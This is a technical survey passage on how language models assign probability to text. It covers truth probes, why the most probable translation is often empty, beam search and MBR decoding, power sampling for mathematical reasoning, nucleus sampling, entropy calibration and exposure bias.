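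A source's reliability can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. The training data also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the statements under one tag and always contradicted those under the other.

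The researchers then trained the model on new aliases under both tags, without any questions. When they later asked about these people, the model answered better if the alias had appeared under the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it grew with model size and with the reliability of the tag. But in one test that asked directly for the person's name, the model did better still on aliases under a tag it had never seen, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. "Reliable" here means only that the statements helped predict the answers in the training data. If those answers had contained a myth, a source that repeated it would have counted as reliable.

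### Representing truth and stating it

A model may distinguish true statements from false ones internally and still output the false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) conclude that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning that a single direction in the space of the model's activations separates true statements from false ones. They support this with probes and causal evidence, and introduce mass-mean probing, which finds the direction from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

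Later work has qualified the finding. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the representation is generally robust for frequent, simple facts but can shift when a statement contains a negation, and probes may pick up peculiarities of one dataset. A model's outputs also sometimes conflict with what a probe detects inside it.

The loss can produce this disagreement because it rewards a representation of truth whenever that helps to predict text, including false text. A model that recognises a passage as a conspiracy theory lowers its loss by continuing the theory. Ravfogel and colleagues saw a simple form of this in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. A linear probe separated the model's representations of true and false statements with over 95% accuracy. Yet the model gave the correct ending of a statement a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.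 Pushing the model's internal state along the direction from false to true tended to raise that probability again, which suggests the model uses this direction when it predicts.

The model trained on agents with invented operators also represented answers it did not give. Probes could recover both the true and the false result of an equation, whichever kind of agent was writing. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both results and then outputs the one that fits the persona.

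This evidence may mean that text prediction already teaches models to tell truth from falsehood, because doing so helps them predict what careful writers will say. Later training would then mainly need to change which answer the model gives. The fine-tuning of Alpaca fits this account, since training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions matched the gain from training on four-fifths.

On the other reading, models represent something that usually coincides with truth, such as agreement with most of the corpus or with a group of writers who tend to agree. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. With equal numbers of truthful and untruthful agents, swapping the two labels would give the same kind of training data, so the model could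 learn that there were two groups but not which one was truthful.

Tests on ordinary facts cannot show whether the direction tracks truth or majority opinion, because the most common answer is usually true. Popular misconceptions can distinguish the two, because a direction that tracked majority opinion would classify as true the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Alpaca's improvement on unseen TruthfulQA questions favours the view that the direction tracks truth, but the much smaller gain on the BIG Bench misconceptions leaves open how much of the improvement came from a habit of contradicting the question.

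## Machine translation and mathematics: whether the most probable sequence is the best one

When a model gave a misconception about broken mirrors a probability of 60%, greedy choice made it the model's only answer. For outputs of many tokens, greedy choice only approximates the mode, which is the most probable sequence, because the most probable next token may not begin that sequence. Developers of machine translation systems have usually used more thorough searches for the mode, assuming it is the best translation. A translation model takes a sentence in one language and assigns a probability to every string of tokens in another. Developers train it on human translations with the same cross-entropy loss.

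### Searching for the most probable translation

The usual method is beam search. At each step, the program extends every partial translation it has kept by every token in the vocabulary, then keeps the n most probable results, where n is the beam width. A width of 1 is greedy search. Beam search can miss the mode by discarding a partial translation that would have led to it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a slower program that always finds the mode.

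Their program uses depth-first search, which extends one partial translation as far as it can before trying another. It starts with the probability of the translation that beam search found as a lower bound on the mode's probability. Each further token multiplies a partial translation's probability by a number below 1, so once the probability falls below the bound, no continuation can be the mode and the program drops that partial translation. When it completes a translation that beats the bound, it raises the bound. When extending a translation, it first tries the token that ends the sentence, because this often raises the bound early.

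With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Pruning makes the search possible because the probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to at most 1. If the bound is 0.001, at most 1,000 beginnings of each length can reach it.

Stahlberg and Byrne used a standard transformer to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German with three search methods. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation, and penalises outputs that are too short.

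| Search method | BLEU | Length ratio | Mode missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The standard model's most probable translation, called the mode, was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. A larger and better model had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gave usable results only because it often failed to find the mode. A beam of 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences, and BLEU fell as wider beams found shorter outputs.

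When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 30–50% of its length. The model thus has a general length bias, meaning it tends to give short outputs the highest probabilities.

A common remedy, length normalisation, divides the log-probability of each translation by its length. On the 48% of test sentences used for this comparison, it raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU and brought the outputs to roughly the right length. Ordinary beam search of width 10, without normalisation, did slightly better at 37.0. The best result, 37.9, came from giving exact search the length of the human translation, so the most probable translation of the right length was usually good.

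### Why an empty output can win

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model assigns heads exactly that probability on each toss. No model can have a lower expected loss. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with exactly 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable, but there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. A sequence sampled from the model will usually contain roughly 60 heads and will almost never be all heads.

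*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison and relates it to the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprise per token is close to the entropy. The coin's entropy is 0.673 nats per toss, but the sequence of 100 heads has a surprise of only 0.511 nats per toss, so it lies outside the typical set. Even a perfect model's most probable sequence can therefore be very different from its data.

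Differences in length make this worse. Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending at once and 0.7 to each of the 20 tokens of a good translation. The good translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty output is more probable, even though sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts. With 40 such tokens, the good translation would be more probable than the empty output only if the probability of ending at once were below 0.0000006.

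The loss gives little incentive to make it that small. Moving the 0.001 of probability to the tokens that do begin translations would lower the loss by only 0.001 nats per sentence, compared with a loss of 7.13 nats on the good 20-token translation. But a search for the mode returns whichever string is most probable, however small the margin.

### Choosing a translation without seeking the mode

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that these failures count more against searching for the mode than against the model or its training. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, without the label smoothing that is often added to the loss. They then compared human translations of held-out sentences with random samples from the models and with beam search outputs. The samples reproduced the lengths, word frequencies and word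 order of the human translations reasonably well in most cases. Beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. One would expect the samples to match better, because the loss rewards a match between whole distributions.

The distributions were also very flat. On the held-out sentences, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered on average 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On test sentences from other sources, they covered 7–9% for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. Empty outputs were rare, with none in 1,000 samples for most sentences and typically just one for the rest.

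A single random sample is not a good translation either, because it includes whatever unlikely words happen to come up. Eikema and Aziz instead recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method that chooses the output most similar, on average, to everything else the model might produce. For a source sentence x, it chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

Σ Q(y | x) u(y, h), summed over possible translations y

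The utility u scores how good h would be if y were the correct translation. Suppose the empty output has a probability of 0.2 and eight good translations have 0.1 each. Let the utility be 1 for identical strings, 0.7 for two different good translations, and 0 for a good translation paired with the empty output. The empty output then has an expected utility of 0.2, while each good translation has 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59. MBR decoding therefore chooses a good translation, even though the empty output is the most probable output.

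If the utility is 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others, MBR decoding is a search for the most probable string. If the utility is instead 1 for any two strings with the same meaning, MBR decoding chooses the most probable meaning.

Summing over all possible translations is infeasible, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and used them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the correct translation. Their utility was METEOR, a similarity score that works for single sentences. The table gives METEOR scores on test sentences from other sources. For the last column, they chose the best of the 30 samples by comparing each with the human translation, which a real system would not have.

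| Languages paired with English | Beam search | One sample | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR decoding clearly beat single samples. It also beat beam search for the languages with little training data, but not for German. The comparison somewhat favours MBR, because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to grade them.

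### Competing explanations

The argument against seeking the mode does not explain why a model gives an empty translation noticeable probability. One possible explanation is label smoothing, which most developers of translation models used at the time. It replaces the one-hot target with a mixture, usually 90% of the observed token and 10% spread evenly over the vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, point out that this moves the minimum of the loss. With that mixture, the best model gives token v the probability 0.9 × P(v) + 0.1/V instead of its true probability P(v), where V is the vocabulary size.

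Each good token therefore loses about a tenth of its probability, and these losses compound over a long sentence, while the empty translation always keeps a probability of at least 0.1/V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a translation of 121 tokens or more is less probable than the empty one, even if the data leaves no doubt about any of its tokens.

Label smoothing accounts for only part of the bias. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained models with and without label smoothing and searched with a beam width of 512. In German-to-English translation, 52.5% of outputs were empty with label smoothing and 43.0% without it. Liang and colleagues found that widening the beam from 4 to 200 lowered BLEU for English-to-German translation from 40.3 to 38.2 without label smoothing and from 40.0 to 37.2 with it.

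Another cause is that sentences of every length end with the same token, so what a network learns about ending after 20 words partly carries over to ending after none. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving each sentence length its own end token. In German-to-English translation, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the typical probability of ending at once dropped from about 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Some length bias remained, as outputs averaged 74% of the length of the human translations, up from 26%.

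The softmax contributes too, because it can never give a token a probability of exactly zero. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that models using a function that allows zeros instead of the softmax were much less likely to rank the empty string above the beam search output.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, instead blame noisy training data, which would give even a perfect model a bad mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions. With 10 bad outputs again, the mode is then bad unless ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, because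 the total probability of the good outputs is divided among so many versions.

A bad mode therefore does not prove that a model is faulty. That reasoning applies when the training data contains the bad output, such as source sentences copied in place of a translation. But Shi and colleagues had removed all empty sentences from their English–German data, so the empty outputs must come from an error in the model. The error added only about 0.00008 nats per sentence to the loss, and it mattered only in a search for the mode.

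Another explanation is local normalisation, the requirement that the probabilities of the next token add up to 1 after every prefix. Stahlberg and Byrne cite Murray and Chiang's argument that a model must then assign probability to the beginning of a sentence before generating the rest, which is hard for long sentences. Eikema and Aziz reply that local normalisation restricts a model only if it must assign probabilities before it has read the whole input, whereas a translation model reads the whole source sentence first. By the chain rule, next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over sentences, including one with no length bias, though local normalisation may still make such a distribution harder to learn.

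### The modes of larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues made exact search efficient enough for language models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 written instructions. The mode, or most probable response, was empty for 70.7% of the instructions in LLaMA, a base model. It was empty for 16% in Alpaca and 7.7% in Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on full responses. Some other modes were also useless, such as a repetition of the prompt, but many were good. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly responses to factual questions that have a single answer. Open-ended requests were more likely to have an empty mode, as one would expect if the probability is split among many good responses.

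Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, from a translation model and a small story-writing model. These outputs were almost always fluent and relevant once the length allowed a complete sentence. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) concludes from the same line of work that scale had not removed the problem. However, LLaMA-7B is small by current standards, and nobody appears to have published exact modes for recent large models.

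Seeking the mode can also remove errors. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a model is trained on 100-word stories in which every word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A sample contains 10 mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. Yet the mode has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled.

### Sampling from powers of sequence probability

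Mathematical reasoning may resemble the misspelled stories more than it resembles translation. If a model usually takes the right next step and its mistakes vary, correct solutions should have higher probabilities than most individual wrong ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to exploit this without going all the way to the mode. They sample whole sequences in proportion to a power of their probability:

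π(x) = Q(x)^α / Σ Q(x′)^α, where the sum runs over all sequences x′

With α = 1 this is the model's own distribution, and as α grows it concentrates on the most probable sequence. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α differs from this operation because it raises probabilities to the power α one token at a time and rescales them after each token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A is always followed by the same continuation, while B is followed by one of four equally likely continuations. The sequence that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, and the four that begin with B have 0.15 each.

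| First token | Model | Squared sequence probability | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one continuation | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| B, four continuations | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Squaring the sequences gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 for B, which become 0.64 and 0.36 after rescaling. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first tokens alone, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so B's lead grows. In general, the power distribution gives a next token v a weight of

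Q(v)^α × Σ Q(continuation | v)^α

The squared probabilities of the continuations sum to 1 for A and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for B. Temperature sampling leaves this sum out, so it does not account for how uncertain the text becomes after each choice. Karan and Du suggest that the sum matters for reasoning because including it lowers the chance of choosing steps that look likely but lead to many improbable continuations.

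### How the sampler works

Calculating the factor exactly would mean examining every continuation. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s for sampling from a distribution whose normalising sum is unknown. The program holds a current text x, picks a random position in it, and rewrites everything from there to produce a new text x′. It then accepts x′ with probability

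min(1, [Q(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [Q(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If it rejects x′, it keeps x. The normalising sum cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. After enough steps, the texts the program holds follow the power distribution.

In the example with A and B, let α = 2 and let the program propose whole sequences sampled from the model. The ratio simplifies to Q(x′)/Q(x). The program always accepts a move from a sequence with probability 0.15 to the one with probability 0.40, and accepts the reverse move 37.5% of the time. In the long run, it spends 64% of its steps on the sequence that begins with A.

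Real solutions have hundreds of tokens, so Karan and Du build them in blocks of 192 tokens. After the model adds each block at temperature 0.25, the program attempts ten rewrites, each starting anywhere in the text so far. For a solution of average length, 679 tokens, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table compares accuracy on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The last column gives results for models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

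| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
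| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. The largest margin, almost 60 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is weak evidence for power sampling, because reinforcement learning had lowered that model's score below what ordinary sampling achieved. Low temperature alone also produced most of the gain on MATH500, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

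### Tests of the explanation

Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation the method requires. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial solutions in parallel, weights each by how strongly the power distribution favours it, and periodically replaces low-weight solutions with copies of high-weight ones. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain about the next token.

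Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these programs sample from the power distribution at all. In their tests, both Karan and Du's algorithm and Power-SMC behaved like a search for probable text. At higher values of α, Karan and Du's algorithm accepted almost only rewrites that raised the probability, and it often got stuck. With Power-SMC, 64 parallel solutions ended up sharing only six distinct beginnings.

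If the gains come from selection, a simpler search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues generated several solutions at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this method scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.1% for low temperature alone and 70.6% for Power-SMC. Copying the most probable partial solutions every 64 tokens raised the score to 70.0%. With the instruction-tuned version, the simple selection matched Power-SMC at 77%. These results support the view that much of the gain comes from selection, though Talwar and colleagues did not measure the original sampler's accuracy.

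They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen model then had the best score of any method on both tests, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, so aiming at the power distribution can help. But the Qwen base model collapsed into very short outputs. Raising probabilities to the fourth power favours short text for the same reason that the mode of a translation model is often empty. Existing samplers seem to avoid this problem because they don't reach the power distribution, just as beam search avoided empty translations because it didn't find the mode. Karan and Du's solutions were slightly longer than ordinary ones, at 679 tokens against 600.

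### When sequence probability tracks quality

There is an exact condition for when a higher power helps. Let J(α) be the probability that a sequence sampled from the power distribution is correct. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that

dJ/dα = Cov(correctness, log Q(x))

where correctness is 1 or 0, and the covariance is over sequences sampled at the current α. Raising the power slightly therefore increases accuracy if correct sequences have higher log-probabilities, on average, than incorrect ones. Because the distribution changes with α, the sign of the covariance can change as well.

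Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.12 to each of three solutions that reach the correct answer to a problem. It assigns 0.25 to one wrong solution and 0.01 to each of 39 others, which reach different wrong answers.

| α | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 2 | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

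Raising the power α at first improves accuracy because it removes scattered errors. Beyond about 1.5, it lowers accuracy because the single most probable solution is wrong. A majority vote over many samples gets worse at a lower α than a single sample does. At α = 2, a single sample is still right more often than at α = 1, but the vote has switched to the wrong answer.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in practice. They compared majority votes over ordinary samples with votes over samples at α = 4, using three models and three tests. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points, even where the total probability of correct solutions had risen. They also show that the effect of α depends on how much the log-probabilities of a problem's solutions vary. The same value can barely change the distribution for one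 problem and nearly reduce it to a single solution for another, so no fixed power suits every problem.

Even among texts of the same length, a more probable text can be a worse one. Eikema and Aziz cite experiments on open-ended text in which human ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. Comparing outputs of similar length removes the advantage of short ones, but the most probable text may still be dull or repetitive.

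In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's power sampling on newer base models. On MATH-500, accuracy was 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points higher than with sampling at temperature 0.6. On problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. The Qwen3-4B base model solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems with power sampling, 16.7% with greedy choice and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Across the AIME problems, power sampling also raised the share of responses that reached no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

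Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the reinforcement-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed (about 4% of the time). On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the same opening word but used the base model's own top token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. On these problems, the base model did not rank some of the decisive steps first, so concentrating its probability on its top-ranked tokens could not produce them.

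## Long passages of generated text: how errors accumulate over many tokens

In translation, a search for the most probable text mainly fails by returning text that is too short. In longer, open-ended writing, it tends to return repetitive text. Plain sampling avoids the repetition, but the text often drifts into nonsense.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed both failures with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters. The prompt was the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of one Mexican university over and over. Sampling at temperature 1 produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who talked to reporters about lunch. With a width of 64 or more, beam search returned an empty continuation, as also happens in translation.

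Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability a language model gave to a phrase rose each time the phrase was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. The loss plausibly encourages this, because a real text that has already repeated a phrase several times, such as a song lyric, is likely to repeat it again.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the incoherence of sampled text to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. Suppose unsuitable tokens together have 1% of the probability at each step. This adds only about 0.01 nats per token to the loss, but a passage of 200 tokens, the longest in the study, has an 87% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token, and the model then has to continue from it.

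### Cutting off the tail

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and p is 0.95, the program keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.9375 and 0.0625. With the same p, it keeps 950 of 1,000 equally likely tokens.

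The older top-k method always keeps the same number of tokens. With k = 40, it keeps dozens of poor candidates when one token is nearly certain, and drops 960 good ones when 1,000 are equally likely.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation of why sampling methods that discard tokens below a probability threshold work. It proves that such a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. If a model never gives an impossible token more than a certain probability, any token it gives a higher probability must be possible.

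Truncation also removes much of what people would write. Suppose a model matches the distribution of human text perfectly, and its nucleus holds exactly 95% of the probability at every step. Only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of 100-token human passages would stay inside the nucleus throughout. Nucleus sampling could never produce the other 99.4%, so the truncated distribution has an infinite loss on human text.

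### Entropy calibration

One way to detect incoherence or repetition is to compare how surprising the model's own text is to the model with how surprising human text is. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two averages agree:

average of −log Q(text) over text from the model = average of −log Q(text) over human text

A model is entropy-calibrated when the entropy of its generated text equals its loss on real text. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the generated text tends to be incoherent, and if it is lower, the text tends to be repetitive. A perfect model is entropy-calibrated, but so is a model that ignores context and gives every word its overall frequency, so calibration alone does not show that a model is good.

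Zucchet and Linderman also found that entropy matched loss, but they averaged next-token entropy over prefixes from real text. Here the model generates the prefixes, and training on real prefixes does not guarantee that entropy will still match loss.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, which corresponds to a loss of 3.17 nats per token. In long passages of its own text, the equivalent figure was 61.2, or 4.11 nats. Three other models of the time, two of them with an older design, showed the same upward drift.

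A low loss does not rule out such a gap. Let ε be the average KL divergence per token between human text and the model. By the chain rule, the divergence over T tokens is εT. Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions, and this limit grows with the square root of their divergence. Braverman and colleagues used it to derive a maximum gap of roughly √(2εT) × ln M nats per token, where M is the vocabulary size. The bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 1/(2T), because it is then larger than ln M, the highest possible entropy.

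Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, summarise the result as a possible gap of ε + √(εt) at step t, leaving out the constants and the vocabulary factor. With ε = 0.01, this formula gives 0.11 nats at the first token and 3.17 at the thousandth.

Braverman and colleagues also give an example in which the worst case occurs. A model writes perfect text, but at each token it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. For T = 1,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the loss, but 63% of the model's 1,000-token passages switch to random words, and about 37% of all its tokens are random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model's own text has an average entropy of about 5.9 nats per token.

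### Rare tokens as a cause of derailment

Cao and colleagues asked whether this problem goes away as models and their training data grow. They began with a simplified model that reads m tokens, drawn independently from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. (This α is unrelated to the power in power sampling.) To generate text, the model picks at random from the tokens it has read. If it picks a token it has read only once, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a constant C from then on.

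Let q be the share of training tokens that occur only once, like the singleton rate for birthdays. The model derails with probability q at each step. As long as qt is small, the model's entropy at step t is too high by about qtC, so this excess grows in proportion to the length of the text.

For large m, the expected value of q is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

More data turns some singletons into familiar tokens, but it also brings in new singletons from the tail. Ten times as much data makes derailment 2.2 times less likely per step if α = 1.5 (an exponent of −1/3), but only 1.2 times less likely if α = 1.1. The improvement disappears as α approaches 1, a typical value for word frequencies in prose.

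Real models use word order and can often handle rare words. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to rare concepts, because a larger corpus always contains new things that occur only once.

### Measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters

They tested the prediction on base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, the researchers used 5,000 examples and limited samples to 1,024 tokens. They gave the models the first 128 tokens of the human text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one.

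The loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while entropy on the models' own text kept rising. The researchers defined the calibration error as the difference between average entropy and average loss, then fitted a power law to how it changed with model size. An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means that the error falls faster as models grow.

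| Dataset | α of token frequencies | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model ten times as large has a calibration error only 26% smaller if the exponent is −0.13, and 55% smaller if it is −0.35. To illustrate how slowly the error falls for prose, Cao and colleagues use an exponent of −0.10, at which a tenfold reduction would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. They fitted their exponents to model size, so this figure assumes that developers increase the data in proportion to model size.

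The theory correctly predicts that code improves faster than prose, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship with α, as the researchers acknowledge. The formula also assumes an infinite vocabulary, whose probabilities cannot add up to 1 when α is below 1, so it does not strictly apply to Wikipedia, where α is below 1.

The difference between older and newer families may matter more for current models. Cao and colleagues speculate that newer families improve faster because their developers add a late stage of training on better and less varied text. Only Pythia's training details are public, so the study could not separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

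One continuation from Qwen2.5-14B with an entropy of about 0.5 nats per token was a numbered list of tropical storms. At about 2.5 nats, the text was fluent, and at 7.6 nats it consisted of stray characters and fragments of web code. Some of the low-entropy excerpts repeated the training data word for word.

### Lower entropy, higher loss

Users of chat systems rarely see this kind of breakdown, partly because developers usually lower the temperature, truncate the distribution or train the model further. Cao and colleagues measured how two of these remedies affect entropy and loss.

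Lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. This is expected if training has already brought the model close to the best temperature for predicting human text, as Zucchet and Linderman's results suggest. Similar temperatures removed the calibration error in small and large models, which fits the finding that they were about equally miscalibrated.

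Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. The loss on human text measures how well a model covers what people write, so the effects mean that in both cases the model's output became more stable but less diverse. Llama 3 was an exception, since instruction tuning seemed to increase its calibration error. The researchers suspected a fault in how the model's text is split into tokens, but they had not resolved it.

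### A correction that looks ahead

Braverman and colleagues had already described a correction without this trade-off. It adjusts the model's distribution as power sampling does, but chooses the power a to minimise the loss on human text:

L(a) = −a × (average of log Q over human text) + log Σ Q(text)^a

The slope of this loss is zero when log Q has the same average over text from the adjusted model as over human text, and the adjusted model is then entropy-calibrated. Its loss cannot be higher than the original model's, because a = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, was one of the options. But nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts.

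Cao and colleagues approximate this correction one token at a time. They give each candidate token v a new probability proportional to

exp[(1 + λ) log Q(v | prefix) − λ F(v)]

where F(v) is the future entropy, the total entropy of everything the model would go on to write after v. If λ is positive, the first part acts like a lower temperature, and the second reduces the probability of tokens that lead to uncertain text.

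Suppose a common token has a probability of 96%, and two rare tokens have 2% each. One rare token is harmless, while the other derails the text and adds 10 nats of future entropy. With λ = 0.1, the harmless token falls to 1.4% and the derailing one to 0.5%. Lowering the temperature by the same amount would leave both at 1.4%, because it can't suppress one of two equally likely tokens more than the other.

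The procedure works backwards from the last position. At each position, it chooses λ to minimise the loss on human text, then trains predictors of future entropy for the previous position. Cao and colleagues prove that, if these predictors are accurate, the adjusted model's entropy is close to its loss, and its loss is no higher than the original model's. The proof assumes that some efficient method can train such predictors.

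The procedure needs a separate predictor for every token at every position, or about 100 million predictors for passages of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Each predictor also needs many sampled continuations as training data. The theorem shows that stability need not reduce diversity in principle, but it does not provide a usable method.

### Exposure bias and self-recovery

A broader explanation for why errors accumulate is that a model trained with teacher forcing never learns to continue from its own mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls this exposure bias and proposes training the model on sequences it has generated itself.

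Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compare the problem to imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions and may end up in situations the expert never faced. They report that exposure bias makes errors accumulate and leads to poor generated text. They also argue that perplexity fails to capture this accumulation, which makes sense because perplexity is measured on prefixes written by humans.

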